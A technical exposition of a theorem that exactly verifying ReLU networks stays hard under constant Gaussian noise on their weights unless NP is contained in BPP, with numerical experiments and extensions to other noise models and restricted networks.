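If $t$ is positive, the probability that noise changes the verdict is at most $e^{-t^2/(2D^2)}$. The three terms are the margin, the allowance for rounding and the average noise, all measured in units of $\sigma$. The theorem does not refer to clauses, so any reduction to networks with one hidden layer can use it, provided its margin exceeds the average weighted error by enough.

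For the clause network, $\Gamma = m/60$ and $1/\sigma = 2048$. Soltanalian uses only that the grid step is no larger than $\sigma$, and replaces $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ by the slightly larger fraction 5/6, which keeps the arithmetic exact:

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{2048\,m}{60} - \frac{23\,m}{2} - \frac56 \cdot 23\,m \;=\; \frac{52\,m}{15} \;\approx\; 3.47\,m.$$

Then

$$\frac{t^2}{2D^2} \;\ge\; \frac{(52m/15)^2}{2 \times 43m} \;\approx\; 0.14\,m \;\ge\; \frac{m}{8},$$

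so the verdict changes with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. For 64 clauses, the fewest that the construction allows, this is about 0.03 per cent. For 6,000 clauses it is $e^{-750}$, or less than one in $10^{325}$.

Soltanalian describes the noise level $2^{-11}$ as conservative and not optimised, but it is the largest power of two that works with these influences. At $2^{-10}$, the average weighted error would be about $0.0173m$, just above the margin of $m/60 \approx 0.0167m$, so the transfer theorem would not apply. The error reaches the margin near $\sigma = 0.00094$. Using the actual output weights in place of 2 would raise this threshold to about 0.002.

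The allowance for rounding is also far larger than necessary. The $23m/2$ in the calculation above allows for a grid step as large as $\sigma$, which could use up a third of the margin. But the precision guard keeps the step to at most $2^{-20}$, which is 512 times smaller than $\sigma$. With this step and the same influences, $t$ would be about $15.8m$ instead of $3.47m$, and the probability of a changed verdict would be below $e^{-2.8m}$.

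The theorem about verifiers needs only a small constant failure probability, not such a tiny one. For 64 clauses or more, Chebyshev's inequality, using only the variance of $W$, already gives a failure probability below one in a thousand if we take the fine grid into account. The proof does, however, need a margin that grows as fast as the average error.

Giving every clause its own literal units also helps, because separate units have independent errors, which tend to average out. In a network with one hidden layer, merging identical literal units by adding their output weights would give a variable that occurs in a thousand clauses a unit with an output weight of about 667, far outside the permitted range. An error in that unit's bias would also affect all thousand clauses at once. In Wurm's network with two hidden layers, by contrast, each literal has a single pair of units, shared by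 every clause containing it. If a few variables occur in most clauses, the sum of squared influences can grow like $m^2$, and the total error then varies much more from one draw of the noise to the next.

The errors average out because the noise in separate clauses is independent, so the proof needs no extra gadget to force this. Boodaghians and colleagues used a random zero-sum game for that purpose in their proof that two-player games stay hard at constant noise.

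### The same argument with graph cuts

The transfer theorem also applies to the cut network of Froese and colleagues if every edge has weight 1, so the theorem doesn't depend on a particular clause gadget. Soltanalian presents this as another natural route to the result, and thanks Froese for emphasising the connection with existing gap reductions.

The underlying problem is MAX-CUT, which asks for the division of a graph's nodes into two groups that cuts the most edges. The strongest known NP-hardness result, which goes back to Håstad, applies to approximation factors above 16/17 (Heilman, 2026, *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT*). The corresponding gap problem is to tell whether a graph with $E$ edges has a cut of at least $s$ edges or no cut much larger than $16s/17$. A random division cuts half the edges on average, so every graph has a cut of at least $E/2$ edges, and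 $s$ must be larger than that. The two cases therefore differ by about $E/34$ or more, and a threshold halfway between them has a margin of about $E/68$.

The influences are simpler than in the clause network. Each edge has two hidden units. Each unit has two incoming weights and a bias, all three with influence 2, and an output weight with influence 1 because the unit never outputs more than 1. This gives 7 per unit and 14 per edge, so the average weighted error is about $11.2\,\sigma E$. It stays below the margin up to $\sigma \approx 0.0013$, a slightly higher limit than for the clause network. At $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, the average error is just over a third of the margin.

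The edges need equal weights because the noise depends on the number of edges and the margin depends on their weights. In a graph with a few heavy edges and many light ones, each light edge would add as much noise as a heavy one but hardly anything to the margin. Heilman notes that the weighted and unweighted versions are equally hard to approximate, so requiring equal weights does not make the problem easier.

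Under the Unique Games Conjecture, an open conjecture about distinguishing almost solvable systems of simple equations from almost unsolvable ones, MAX-CUT is NP-hard to approximate beyond a factor of about 0.879. The two cases would then be about twice as far apart, so the network could tolerate about twice as much noise.

### Checking the lemma with an exact solver

Soltanalian accompanied the proof with several numerical checks. One compared the predicted and computed maxima of the base network, without noise, on 18 random formulas. A separate audit repeated that comparison on 64 more formulas, including some in which a clause contains the same variable twice or both a variable and its negation. The largest discrepancy was below $10^{-14}$.

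The audit also tested the sensitivity lemma. For each of 32 pairs of base and noisy networks, Soltanalian used a mixed-integer solver to calculate the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the box. The difference was smaller than $W$ every time.

Such a solver handles each ReLU with a yes-or-no variable. Suppose a unit receives a number $z$ between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$. The constraints on its output $y$ are

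$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le U\alpha, \qquad y \le z - L(1 - \alpha), \qquad \alpha \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The second and fourth constraints force $y = z$ when $\alpha = 1$, and the first and third force $y = 0$ when $\alpha = 0$. The rest of the problem is linear, and the solver searches over the values of $\alpha$ until it can show that no better solution exists. $L$ and $U$ are exact here because, with one hidden layer, the extreme values of $z$ occur at corners of the box.

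These calculations use floating-point numbers, so a reported optimum is strong evidence but not a proof. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* found floating-point errors in several leading verifiers. The constants in the proof are less exposed to such errors because Soltanalian's audit checked them in exact rational arithmetic.

### How much noise the verdict tolerates in practice

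The sensitivity lemma assumes the worst case for every error, so the verdict should survive more noise than the proof allows. To measure how much more, Soltanalian needed the exact maximum of each of thousands of noisy networks. He used the two eight-clause networks on three variables as blocks, one a satisfiable block and the other a gap block, whose formula is unsatisfiable. Each has 32 ReLUs and a margin of 1/6.

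With only three inputs, the maximum can be found by listing candidate points. Each ReLU switches on at a plane in the cube of inputs, and these planes together with the cube's six faces divide the cube into cells. The network is linear on each cell, so its maximum is at a corner of some cell, where at least three planes meet. There are 38 planes in all, and hence

$$\binom{38}{3} = 8{,}436$$

ways to choose three of them. Soltanalian calculated every intersection, discarded those outside the cube or without a unique point, and ran the network on the rest. A mixed-integer solver reproduced 44 of the resulting maxima to within $8 \times 10^{-15}$.

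This method does not extend to larger inputs. Froese and colleagues estimate that listing the corners takes roughly $n^d$ steps for $n$ planes and $d$ inputs. Even a small formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses gives 180 planes, and there are more than $10^{15}$ ways to choose 10 of them.

Soltanalian instead built larger networks from separate blocks. If the blocks share no inputs and their outputs are added, the network's maximum is the sum of the blocks' maxima plus the noisy output bias. He optimised 300 noisy blocks of each kind at each of ten noise levels from 0.0015 to 0.063. He then drew repeatedly from these blocks to form networks of up to 128 blocks, with 50,000 combinations for each size and noise level. The largest networks had 4,096 ReLUs and 14,337 noisy parameters.

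At $\sigma = 0.042$, a single block kept its original verdict in 69.5 per cent of cases, with the satisfiable and gap families weighted equally. Networks of 128 blocks kept theirs in 99.1 per cent. The larger networks are more reliable because blocks where the noise raises the margin offset blocks where it lowers it. The average margin left per block stays positive, while the spread of that average shrinks with the square root of the number of blocks, by a factor of about 11 for 128 blocks.

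The figure of 99.1 per cent is approximate. All 50,000 combinations reuse the same 300 blocks of each kind, so any error in the average of those 300 affects every combination. That error is typically about two thirds as large as the spread between networks of 128 blocks. The true rate could easily differ by a few percentage points, although the upward trend is clear.

At $\sigma = 0.063$, adding blocks no longer brings the rate close to 100 per cent. Soltanalian explains that noise shifts the maximum systematically to one side, and that combining blocks amplifies the shift. Much of the shift probably comes from a tie in the gap block. All eight corners of its cube give the same output, 7/3, because each makes exactly one clause false. Noise breaks this tie, and the maximum then follows the corner with the largest upward error. If the errors at the eight corners were independent, the largest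 would average 1.4 standard deviations above zero. They are correlated, so the real shift is smaller, but it only has to exceed 1/6 on average for large gap networks to become unsafe almost every time. The satisfiable block has a single best corner, and an upward shift there moves the maximum away from the threshold, so it does not endanger the verdict.

Formulas whose clauses share variables can have far more than eight nearly tied assignments per eight clauses, so we can't assume that the value 0.042 for these block networks holds for clause networks in general. The block networks also provide no evidence about how long verification takes. Their inputs are separate, and anyone who notices this can solve the 128 blocks one at a time, so even the largest networks in the experiment are easy to verify with or without noise. Soltanalian therefore calls the experiments an illustration of the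 mechanism and doesn't offer them as evidence about trained networks.

### The proved, certified and observed levels

In a second experiment, Soltanalian measured how often $W$ stays below the margin, in which case the lemma certifies the verdict. He drew 12,000 noisy blocks at each of 37 noise levels and combined them into 40,000 networks of each size.

When every block carries a contradiction, the noise level at which the lemma certifies half of the draws hardly depends on the number of blocks $q$. It is 0.00115 for one block and 0.00113 for 128. A power-law fit in $q$ gives an exponent of −0.0035, compared with a predicted 0. For the networks with only one contradictory block and a fixed margin, the exponent is −1.014, so the noise level falls almost exactly as $1/q$.

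| Noise level $\sigma$ | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Clause networks for all of Håstad's formulas | Verdict unchanged except with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$ |
| 0.0011 | Block networks of any tested size | Lemma certifies the verdict in half of the draws |
| 0.042 | Block networks, 128 blocks | Verdict unchanged in 99.1 per cent of cases |
| 0.063 | Block networks | Rate no longer approaches 100 per cent |

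The first two levels are close because they come from the same bound. For one block, $W$ averages about $142\sigma$, which equals the margin of 1/6 near $\sigma = 0.0012$. The blocks also have a wider margin per clause, 1/48 compared with 1/60 in the theorem.

The observed level is nearly 40 times the certified one, mainly because errors cancel. At the corner (0, 0, 0) of a gap block, half of the literal units are off, so their errors have no effect. Errors in the incoming weights don't matter either, because every input is zero. The remaining errors are as likely to raise the output as to lower it, except those in units at the point of switching on. The output at that corner therefore has a standard deviation of about $4\sigma$, far less than the $142\sigma$ the lemma allows for.

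A proof could try to use this cancellation, but it would have to control the noisy output at every input at once, including the input where the errors cancel least. The sum of absolute errors is a crude bound, but it covers the whole box in one step.

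## From a fast verifier to a randomised algorithm for satisfiability

Because the verdict almost always survives the noise, anyone who could verify noisy clause networks quickly could also decide quickly whether a formula is satisfiable. Soltanalian makes this precise. Suppose there is an exact verifier whose expected running time at $\sigma = 2^{-11}$ is polynomial for every base network. The following procedure then decides satisfiability:

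1. Use Håstad's reduction to translate the given formula into an instance of the E3SAT gap problem, and make 64 copies of it.
2. Build the clause network for all $m$ clauses, with threshold $19m/60$.
3. Add rounded and clipped Gaussian noise to every weight and bias.
4. Run the verifier on the noisy network, and stop it after 100 times its expected running time.
5. Answer "satisfiable" if the verifier reported "unsafe", and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

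The third and fourth steps need some care because a computer can't draw a Gaussian number exactly, and a limit on the average running time doesn't limit the time of a single run.

### The timeout

An algorithm for a problem in BPP has to stop within polynomial time on every run. Markov's inequality gives a safe point at which to stop the verifier. If $T$ is never negative, then

$$\Pr\bigl[\,T \ge 100\,\mathbb{E}\,T\,\bigr] \le \frac{1}{100}.$$

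If the average run takes one hour, for example, then at most 1 per cent of runs can take 100 hours or more. If 2 per cent did, those runs alone would bring the average to at least two hours. The expectation is over both the noise and any random choices inside the verifier, so the inequality covers long runs caused by either.

The procedure needs a polynomial $Q$ that bounds the expected running time in order to determine when to stop. Soltanalian builds $Q$ into the procedure. $Q$ can be unknown, because the theorem is only that a randomised algorithm for satisfiability would exist.

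The timeout also works with the weaker definition of smoothed polynomial time that Bläser and Manthey prefer, which limits the average of $T^\varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. If the average of $\sqrt T$ is at most $M$, then $T$ reaches $10{,}000\,M^2$ in at most 1 per cent of runs, and this timeout is polynomial if $M$ is. Bläser and Manthey prove that an algorithm satisfying their definition exists exactly when some algorithm always stops within polynomial time but may give up on a small fraction of draws. The theorem therefore still applies to a verifier that may return "unknown" on a small fraction of draws.

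### Drawing Gaussian noise with coin tosses

The standard model of a randomised algorithm is a Turing machine that tosses fair coins. This machine cannot sample a Gaussian number exactly, because the number has infinitely many digits, while after $k$ tosses the probability of every outcome is a multiple of $2^{-k}$.

After rounding and clipping, each noisy coefficient has $2^{B+2} + 1$ possible values, or 4,194,305 for $B = 20$. Since $B$ grows no faster than $\log m$, the number of values is polynomial in $m$, and the algorithm can list them all in a table with their probabilities. If the networks needed weights with $m$ digits, the table would be exponentially long.

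For a coefficient with base value $q$, a grid value $r$ strictly between −2 and 2 has the probability

$$p(r) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r + h/2 - q}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - h/2 - q}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $h = 2^{-B}$ is the grid step and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is at most $t$. The values −2 and 2 also receive everything that clipping moves to them. For $q = 1/2$ and $B = 20$, the most likely value is 1/2 itself, with a probability of about 0.0008.

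These probabilities generally have infinitely many digits too, so the algorithm rounds them down to multiples of $2^{-R}$ and adds the remaining probability to the last value in the table. It then tosses $R$ coins, reads the result as a binary fraction, and picks the value at which the running total of the probabilities first exceeds that fraction.

Soltanalian measures the resulting error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. He allows a distance of 1/100 for the whole network and divides it equally among the coefficients. The smallest network has 64 clauses and at most 900 noisy coefficients, so each table must be accurate to within 1/90,000. For $B = 20$, his formula requires 43 coin tosses per coefficient, or about 39,000 in total.

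The sampler has to be this accurate because the verifier is only assumed to be fast under the exact noise distribution. Even a tiny inaccuracy could greatly increase the average running time. For example, an extra one-in-a-million chance of a run with $10^{100}$ steps would add $10^{94}$ steps to the average. The probability of reaching the timeout, however, can rise by at most 1/100, so Soltanalian compares the sampler's distribution with the exact one only after imposing the timeout. The approximation affects which noisy network the verifier receives, but the verifier must still answer correctly for that network.

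### The total error

Noise changes the verdict with probability at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, since there are at least 64 clauses. The timeout and the sampler each add at most 1/100. The procedure therefore errs with probability at most 0.0204, below the 1/3 that BPP allows. Satisfiability would then be in BPP, and so would all of NP.

A further check, which Soltanalian's proof does not need, would remove one of the two kinds of wrong answer. An exact verifier that reports "unsafe" also returns a violating input $x$, where the noisy output exceeds $19m/60$. Let $a$ be the assignment obtained by rounding $x$, and let $u(a)$ be the number of clauses it makes false. If noise has moved the output by less than the margin of $m/60$, then

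$$\frac{m - u(a)}{3} = g(a) \ge g(x) > \frac{19m}{60} - \frac{m}{60} = \frac{3m}{10},$$

so $u(a) < m/10$. The procedure can count the false clauses and answer "satisfiable" only if there are fewer than $m/10$. No assignment does that well on a formula that is far from satisfiable, so the procedure would never call an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable.

### Why the conclusion is not P = NP

The procedure draws the noise at random, so it is randomised even if the verifier is deterministic. It needs the noise because the assumption about the verifier's average running time doesn't bound its running time on the base network. Nearly every draw of the noise would work, but a deterministic algorithm would have to find a suitable one without randomness. Most complexity theorists expect that BPP = P, meaning that every decision problem with an efficient randomised algorithm also has an efficient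 deterministic one. If so, a fast verifier would also imply P = NP.

On a related question, *Open No More* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI released a full derandomisation of algorithms that use only logarithmic memory. The post adds that none of the results in that release bring P versus NP any closer to being solved.

### What would follow if NP were in BPP

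We could also use a fast randomised test for satisfiability to find a satisfying assignment. We would set the first variable to true and test whether the formula is still satisfiable. If it isn't, we would set the variable to false. We would then repeat this for each remaining variable.

The same would be possible for every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one.

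Cryptography would also be in danger. Basu and Sabin quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who expects that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. NP ⊆ BPP would have much the same effect, since attackers can also use randomised algorithms.

The consequences would reach beyond NP. For example, the question of whether a smaller circuit computes the same function as a given one has the form "is there a $y$ such that every $z$ passes a test?", where $y$ is the smaller circuit, $z$ is an input, and the test is whether the two circuits agree on $z$. Questions of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further alternation between "there is" and "every" adds a level.

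If NP were in BPP, a randomised algorithm could check "every $z$ passes" for any given $y$. With enough repetitions, its error probability would be so small that a single string of coin tosses would, with high probability, give the right answer for every $y$. With that string fixed, deciding whether some $y$ passes the check would be an NP problem, so a randomised algorithm could solve it too. Repeating the argument would put every level of the hierarchy inside BPP. Lautemann proved that BPP lies within the second level (*Complexity and Lean*, Computational Complexity, 2026), so the levels above the second would add no new problems, whereas complexity theorists generally believe that every level does.

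### How firmly theorists disbelieve it

Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 showed that a widely used assumption about satisfiability can be wrong. The new algorithm is still far from polynomial, with an exponent of order $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

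A verifier that takes time $T$ on noisy networks would let us solve satisfiability in roughly $100\,T$ time plus polynomial overhead, using networks polynomially larger than the formula. Any lower bound for satisfiability therefore carries over to noisy verification in a weakened form. If we assume that NP is not in BPP, we can conclude only that noisy verification is slower than every polynomial.

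Experts disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP might come. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now feels such a proof "is not far", after reading OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. That proof includes a lower bound that he had not expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Fortnow is more sceptical, and argues in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that even the proof of the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP gives no technique for proving the original, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computation. For example, a randomised algorithm can quickly test whether an algebraic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial, while the corresponding question for logical circuits is NP-complete.

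Soltanalian's theorem would become unconditional if someone proved that satisfiability needs circuits of more than polynomial size, because polynomial-size circuits can simulate every algorithm in BPP. A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough by itself, since NP could still be contained in BPP.

### Any dependence on the noise level

The theorem excludes more than running times of $2^{1/\sigma}$ times a polynomial. It excludes any expected running time of at most

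$$f(1/\sigma) \cdot p(s, B),$$

where $s$ is the size of the network, $p$ is a polynomial and $f$ is any function at all.

The timeout becomes $100\, f(2048)\, p(s, B)$ steps, which is polynomial in the size of the formula because $f(2048)$ is a constant. The procedure needs only this one value of $f$, so $f may grow at any rate and need not be computable. For the same reason, the power of $s$ may depend on the noise level. For example, a running time of $s^{1/\sigma}$ becomes $s^{2048}$, which is still polynomial.

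If the margin were fixed, $\sigma$ would have to shrink as the formula grows. Then $f(1/\sigma)$ would grow too, and the reduction could not rule out a verifier whose running time contains the factor $2^{1/\sigma}$.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem implies that if NP is not in BPP, then for every exact verifier and every polynomial, there are base networks on which the verifier's average running time exceeds the polynomial. These networks may differ between verifiers. For example, a verifier that first tries one stored assignment will be fast on any formula that assignment satisfies, because the assignment almost always remains a violating input after the noise is added.

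Soltanalian notes that noise may also help a particular verifier on particular networks. For example, a program slowed by exact ties between inputs could run faster once noise breaks them. The theorem implies only that no such speedup can make an exact verifier fast on all base networks. It does not predict running times for trained networks, and it allows polynomial-time verifiers for restricted classes, such as networks with a fixed number of inputs.

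A verifier might finish quickly on most noisy versions of every network and still have a very long average running time because of a few extremely slow runs. Soltanalian does not discuss this possibility, but a small change to his procedure rules it out. Suppose a verifier finished within some polynomial time limit on at least 1 per cent of the noise draws for every base network. The procedure could then draw fresh noise 500 times and use the first verdict it gets. The chance that no run finishes in time is below 0.7 per cent. The chance that noise changes the verdict in any of the 500 networks is at most $500e^{-8}$, or about 17 per cent. With a further 1 per cent for sampling errors, the total chance of failure is still below 1/3. So unless NP is in BPP, every exact verifier misses any given polynomial time limit on more than 99 per cent of the noise draws for some base networks.

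### The standing of the proof

Soltanalian published the theorem as a technical report in July 2026. He acknowledges that he used large language models "substantially" to explore the proof, look for errors, design the experiments and draft the text. The proof is short, and a reader can check most of it by hand. Apart from standard facts about Gaussian noise and running times, it relies only on Håstad's theorem, a deep result that is more than twenty years old.

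In his September 2026 paper, Wurm compares the theorem with his own result that verification becomes even harder when the weights are unknowns in the problem. He concludes that the two results "point the same way from opposite directions" and that neither contains the other. He accepts the theorem as stated, so his discussion is not an independent check of the proof.

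## Other noise models and restricted networks

Soltanalian's noise changes only the connections that a base network already has. That suits the clause network, whose hidden units have at most three inputs each. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every input, so adding noise to all of these weights, including the zeros, would be more natural. The clause network tolerates far less noise of this kind, but a different base network restores the full result. Bounds given below without a source are new calculations, not published results.

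### Noise on every possible connection

Researchers add noise either to every number or only to the nonzero ones. Christ and Yannakakis (2022), in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, call these the full and structured perturbation models. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses actions whose outcomes are partly random, for example to reach a target state. Full noise gives every impossible transition a small probability, so the agent eventually reaches the target whatever it does, and nothing remains to optimise. Christ and Yannakakis therefore use the structured model, which leaves zeros unchanged, as Spielman and Teng's zero-preserving noise does.

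For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the clause network has about $4m$ hidden units, so full noise affects about $4mn$ incoming weights instead of at most $6m$. Each weight has influence 2 in the sensitivity bound, which makes the average total error about $6.4\,\sigma mn$. The margin is still $m/60$, so the bound guarantees the verdict only for $\sigma$ below about $1/(400n)$.

This is too pessimistic because it assumes that one input can bring out the worst in every unit's errors at once. Let $G$ be the matrix of standard Gaussian numbers behind the noise, with one row for each of the $M$ hidden units. At an input $x$, noise changes the numbers that the units receive by $\sigma Gx$, so the output moves by at most

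$$2\sigma\|Gx\|_1 \;\le\; 2\sigma\sqrt{M}\,\|Gx\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sigma\sqrt{M}\,\|G\|\,\|x\|_2.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary length, and the operator norm $\|G\|$ is the largest factor by which $G$ can stretch a vector. For a Gaussian matrix, this factor rarely exceeds $\sqrt M + \sqrt n$ by much. Inputs in the unit box have length at most $\sqrt n$. Since $M$ is about $4m$ and $n$ is at most $3m$, the output moves by at most about $15\,\sigma m\sqrt n$. The biases and output weights add about $8\,\sigma m$.

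The verdict therefore holds for $\sigma$ up to about $1/(1000\sqrt n)$. For a million variables, this limit is $10^{-6}$, compared with $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ from the simpler bound.

The result still does not extend to constant noise for this network, and the obstacle lies in the network itself, not just the proof. At a corner where half the inputs are 1, full noise adds a random term with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n/2}$ to each unit's input. For ten million variables and $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, this standard deviation is about 1.1, while no unit in the base network receives an input above 2/3.

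Noise of order $1/\sqrt n$ is still enough to rule out smoothed polynomial time, because any polynomial in $1/\sigma$ is also polynomial in $n$ when $\sigma = 1/(1000\sqrt n)$. But as with a fixed margin, the argument no longer excludes a running time with a factor of $2^{1/\sigma}$.

### Repeating the inputs

A network with many copies of each input can withstand constant noise on every connection. Take a graph with $n$ nodes and the cut network with all edge weights equal to 1, but give each node $n$ inputs instead of one. The two units for the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ become

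$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_{ik} - \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_{jk}\Bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_{jk} - \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_{ik}\Bigr).$$

The output depends only on the average of each node's inputs, so the maximum is $n$ times the size of the largest cut. We also repeat the hidden units until there are at least $n^2$ of them, which multiplies the maximum again. With $M$ hidden units in total, the hardness of approximating MAX-CUT gives a margin of about $nM/136$.

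The network has $n^2$ inputs, so $\|x\|_2$ is at most $n$, and noise in the incoming weights moves the output by at most about $4\,\sigma nM$. Noise in the output weights adds about $0.8\,\sigma nM$. The total change stays below the margin up to $\sigma \approx 1/650$, and at $\sigma = 2^{-11}$ it is about a third of the margin. The rounding grid needs a step well below $1/(136n)$, which takes only about $\log n$ binary digits.

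The repetition works because it multiplies the signal in each hidden unit by $n$ but the noise by only $\sqrt n$. Boodaghians and colleagues used copies of actions for the same purpose in two-player games.

### Relative noise and a noisy specification

Relative noise, which Sharma also uses, multiplies each weight and bias by $1 + \sigma Z$, so larger values change more. Spielman and Teng proposed it as a refinement of zero-preserving noise and asked whether the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity under it.

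For the clause network, relative noise is milder than Soltanalian's because no coefficient is larger than 1. If we multiply each influence by the size of its coefficient, the sum per clause falls from 22.2 to at most 14. The average error then stays below the margin for $\sigma$ up to about 0.0015, compared with 0.00094 without this weighting.

The specification can be noisy too. Suppose the threshold $19m/60$ has an error whose standard deviation is $\sigma$ times the threshold. At $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, the noise in the network reduces the margin by about half on average, and the threshold would have to be off by about 50 standard deviations to eliminate the rest.

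Adding noise to the input box requires a slightly larger noise allowance. Moving one literal's value by a small distance changes its clause's contribution by at most two thirds of that distance. If noise shifts both ends of every input interval, the maximum changes by at most about $2.3\,\sigma m$ on average. This adds about 13 per cent to the $17.7\,\sigma m$ allowance for the weights and biases.

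### Noise as large as the weights

At $\sigma = 1$, noise changes the sign of a weight of 1 about 16 per cent of the time and destroys most of a clause gadget. Even with this much noise, verification does not become an average-case problem if an adversary can repeat a signal many times.

In the repeated cut network, for example, clipping at $\sigma = 1$ lowers the average value of a noisy weight from 1 to about 0.92, and the adversary can adjust the threshold to match. The remaining noise has mean zero, and it averages out to less than the margin with about $500{,}000\,n$ copies of each input and enough copies of each hidden unit. These networks are very large, but their size is still polynomial in the size of the graph, so verification appears to stay hard at every constant noise level.

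The problem is truly average-case only if the noise is too strong for any polynomial amount of repetition to overcome, or if there is no base network. Neither Soltanalian's theorem nor these extensions cover networks whose weights are purely random.

### Networks with few inputs

In all the hard networks so far, the number of inputs grows with the formula or graph. With a fixed number $d$ of inputs and one hidden layer of $w$ units, verification takes polynomial time, because the hyperplanes where the units switch on divide the input space into at most about $w^d$ cells, and one linear program can check each cell. A layer of 1,000 units produces up to about 500,000 cells with two inputs and up to about $3 \times 10^{23}$ with ten.

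Froese and colleagues extend this method to deeper networks. On each cell of the first hidden layer, the second layer's units receive linear functions of the input, so they cut the cell with at most $w$ further hyperplanes. Each later layer does the same to the cells before it. A network with $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer, and at most $w$ units in each hidden layer takes about

$$w^{(\ell-1)d}$$

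steps, times a polynomial. This is polynomial for fixed $d$ and $\ell$, with or without noise. Enumeration also has practical uses. *Hyperlyve* (2026) notes that merely counting the regions is #P-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP problem, even with one hidden layer. Its verifier nevertheless enumerates them in parallel to certify the stability of systems, and outperforms methods that treat the network as a whole.

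The exponent makes enumeration slow even for moderate $d$. A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm, whose running time is some function of $d$ times a fixed power of the instance's size, would be better. The standard evidence against such an algorithm is W[1]-hardness. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for it would give one for finding $k$ mutually connected nodes in a graph, with $k$ as the parameter. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on are defined by circuits with more levels of large gates and contain problems that are presumably harder. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether an $\ell$-layer network has a positive output anywhere is W[$\ell-1$]-hard in $d$.

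The construction for one hidden layer starts from a graph whose nodes have $k$ colours and asks whether it contains $k$ mutually connected nodes, one of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and each node gets a whole number from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The output has a spike of height 1 wherever an input equals the number of a node of its colour. It also has a ridge of height 1 wherever the inputs for two colours add up to the sum of the numbers of two connected nodes of those colours. If the $k$ nodes exist, one spike for each colour and one ridge for each pair of colours meet at a single point, and the maximum is $k + k(k-1)/2$. Otherwise the maximum is at least 1 lower.

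Noise does not remove this difficulty either. A threshold halfway between the two cases gives a margin of 1/2, and the weights and the relevant inputs are polynomial in the size of the graph. After rescaling to the unit box, noise of some inverse-polynomial strength almost always leaves the verdict unchanged. A verifier with expected running time equal to any function of $d$ times a fixed polynomial in the size and $1/\sigma$ would therefore give a randomised fixed-parameter algorithm for this clique problem.

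In September 2026, Froese and colleagues concluded that enumeration is essentially optimal under the exponential time hypothesis, because any exponent growing more slowly than $d$ would contradict the hypothesis. The hypothesis was refuted in October, so it no longer supports this conclusion, but the refutation does not by itself provide a faster verifier. The W-hardness results depend on a weaker assumption and are still informative. Even before the refutation, halving the exponent would have been consistent with known results, and Froese and colleagues list that kind of improvement as an open question.

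Some questions about ReLU networks are easier in low dimensions. A layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In an earlier paper, Froese and colleagues showed that deciding this for one layer is coNP-complete but takes about $(d+1)^d$ steps times a polynomial, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Their algorithm looks for a region where the active units' weights fail to determine the input. At each step, it considers at most $d+1$ units as the next active one. Each choice adds an independent direction, so the search ends after at most $d$ choices. With five inputs, there are at most 7,776 branches, however many units the layer has. This advantage disappears with two or more hidden layers, where Froese and colleagues later proved that deciding injectivity is W-hard.

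### Restrictions on the weights

Monotone networks are easy to verify. If no weight is negative, raising an input never lowers the output, so the output's maximum over the box is at the corner where every input is largest. The verifier needs to run the network only once, at that corner.

Convexity helps much less. A network is convex in its input if all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Minimizing such a network over a box is a linear program, but safety here depends on the maximum. The cut network with all edge weights equal to 1 is convex, and its maximum encodes MAX-CUT. At $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, its output weights almost never become negative, so exact verification stays hard under constant noise even for convex networks.

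Restricting networks to small, sparse weights doesn't help either. Froese and colleagues note that each hidden unit in their one-layer networks has only a constant number of nonzero weights, all polynomially bounded. They think a useful restriction would have to keep the number of linear regions small, but find it unclear which natural assumption would do this or whether trained networks would satisfy it.

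### Approximating the maximum

A verifier does not avoid the problem by only estimating the maximum. Froese and colleagues show that approximating the maximum over a region given by linear inequalities is NP-hard for every multiplicative factor, even with one hidden layer. This is because an estimate within any factor would reveal whether the maximum is positive, which is already hard to decide.

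The usefulness of a multiplicative estimate depends on the output bias. If a network's maximum is either 0 or 1, an estimate within a factor of three separates the two cases, but adding 1 to the output bias changes the values to 1 and 2, which the estimate may not separate. Rough estimates are easy for clause networks because the 7/8 guarantee for clauses with three different variables puts the maximum between $7m/24$ and $m/3$.

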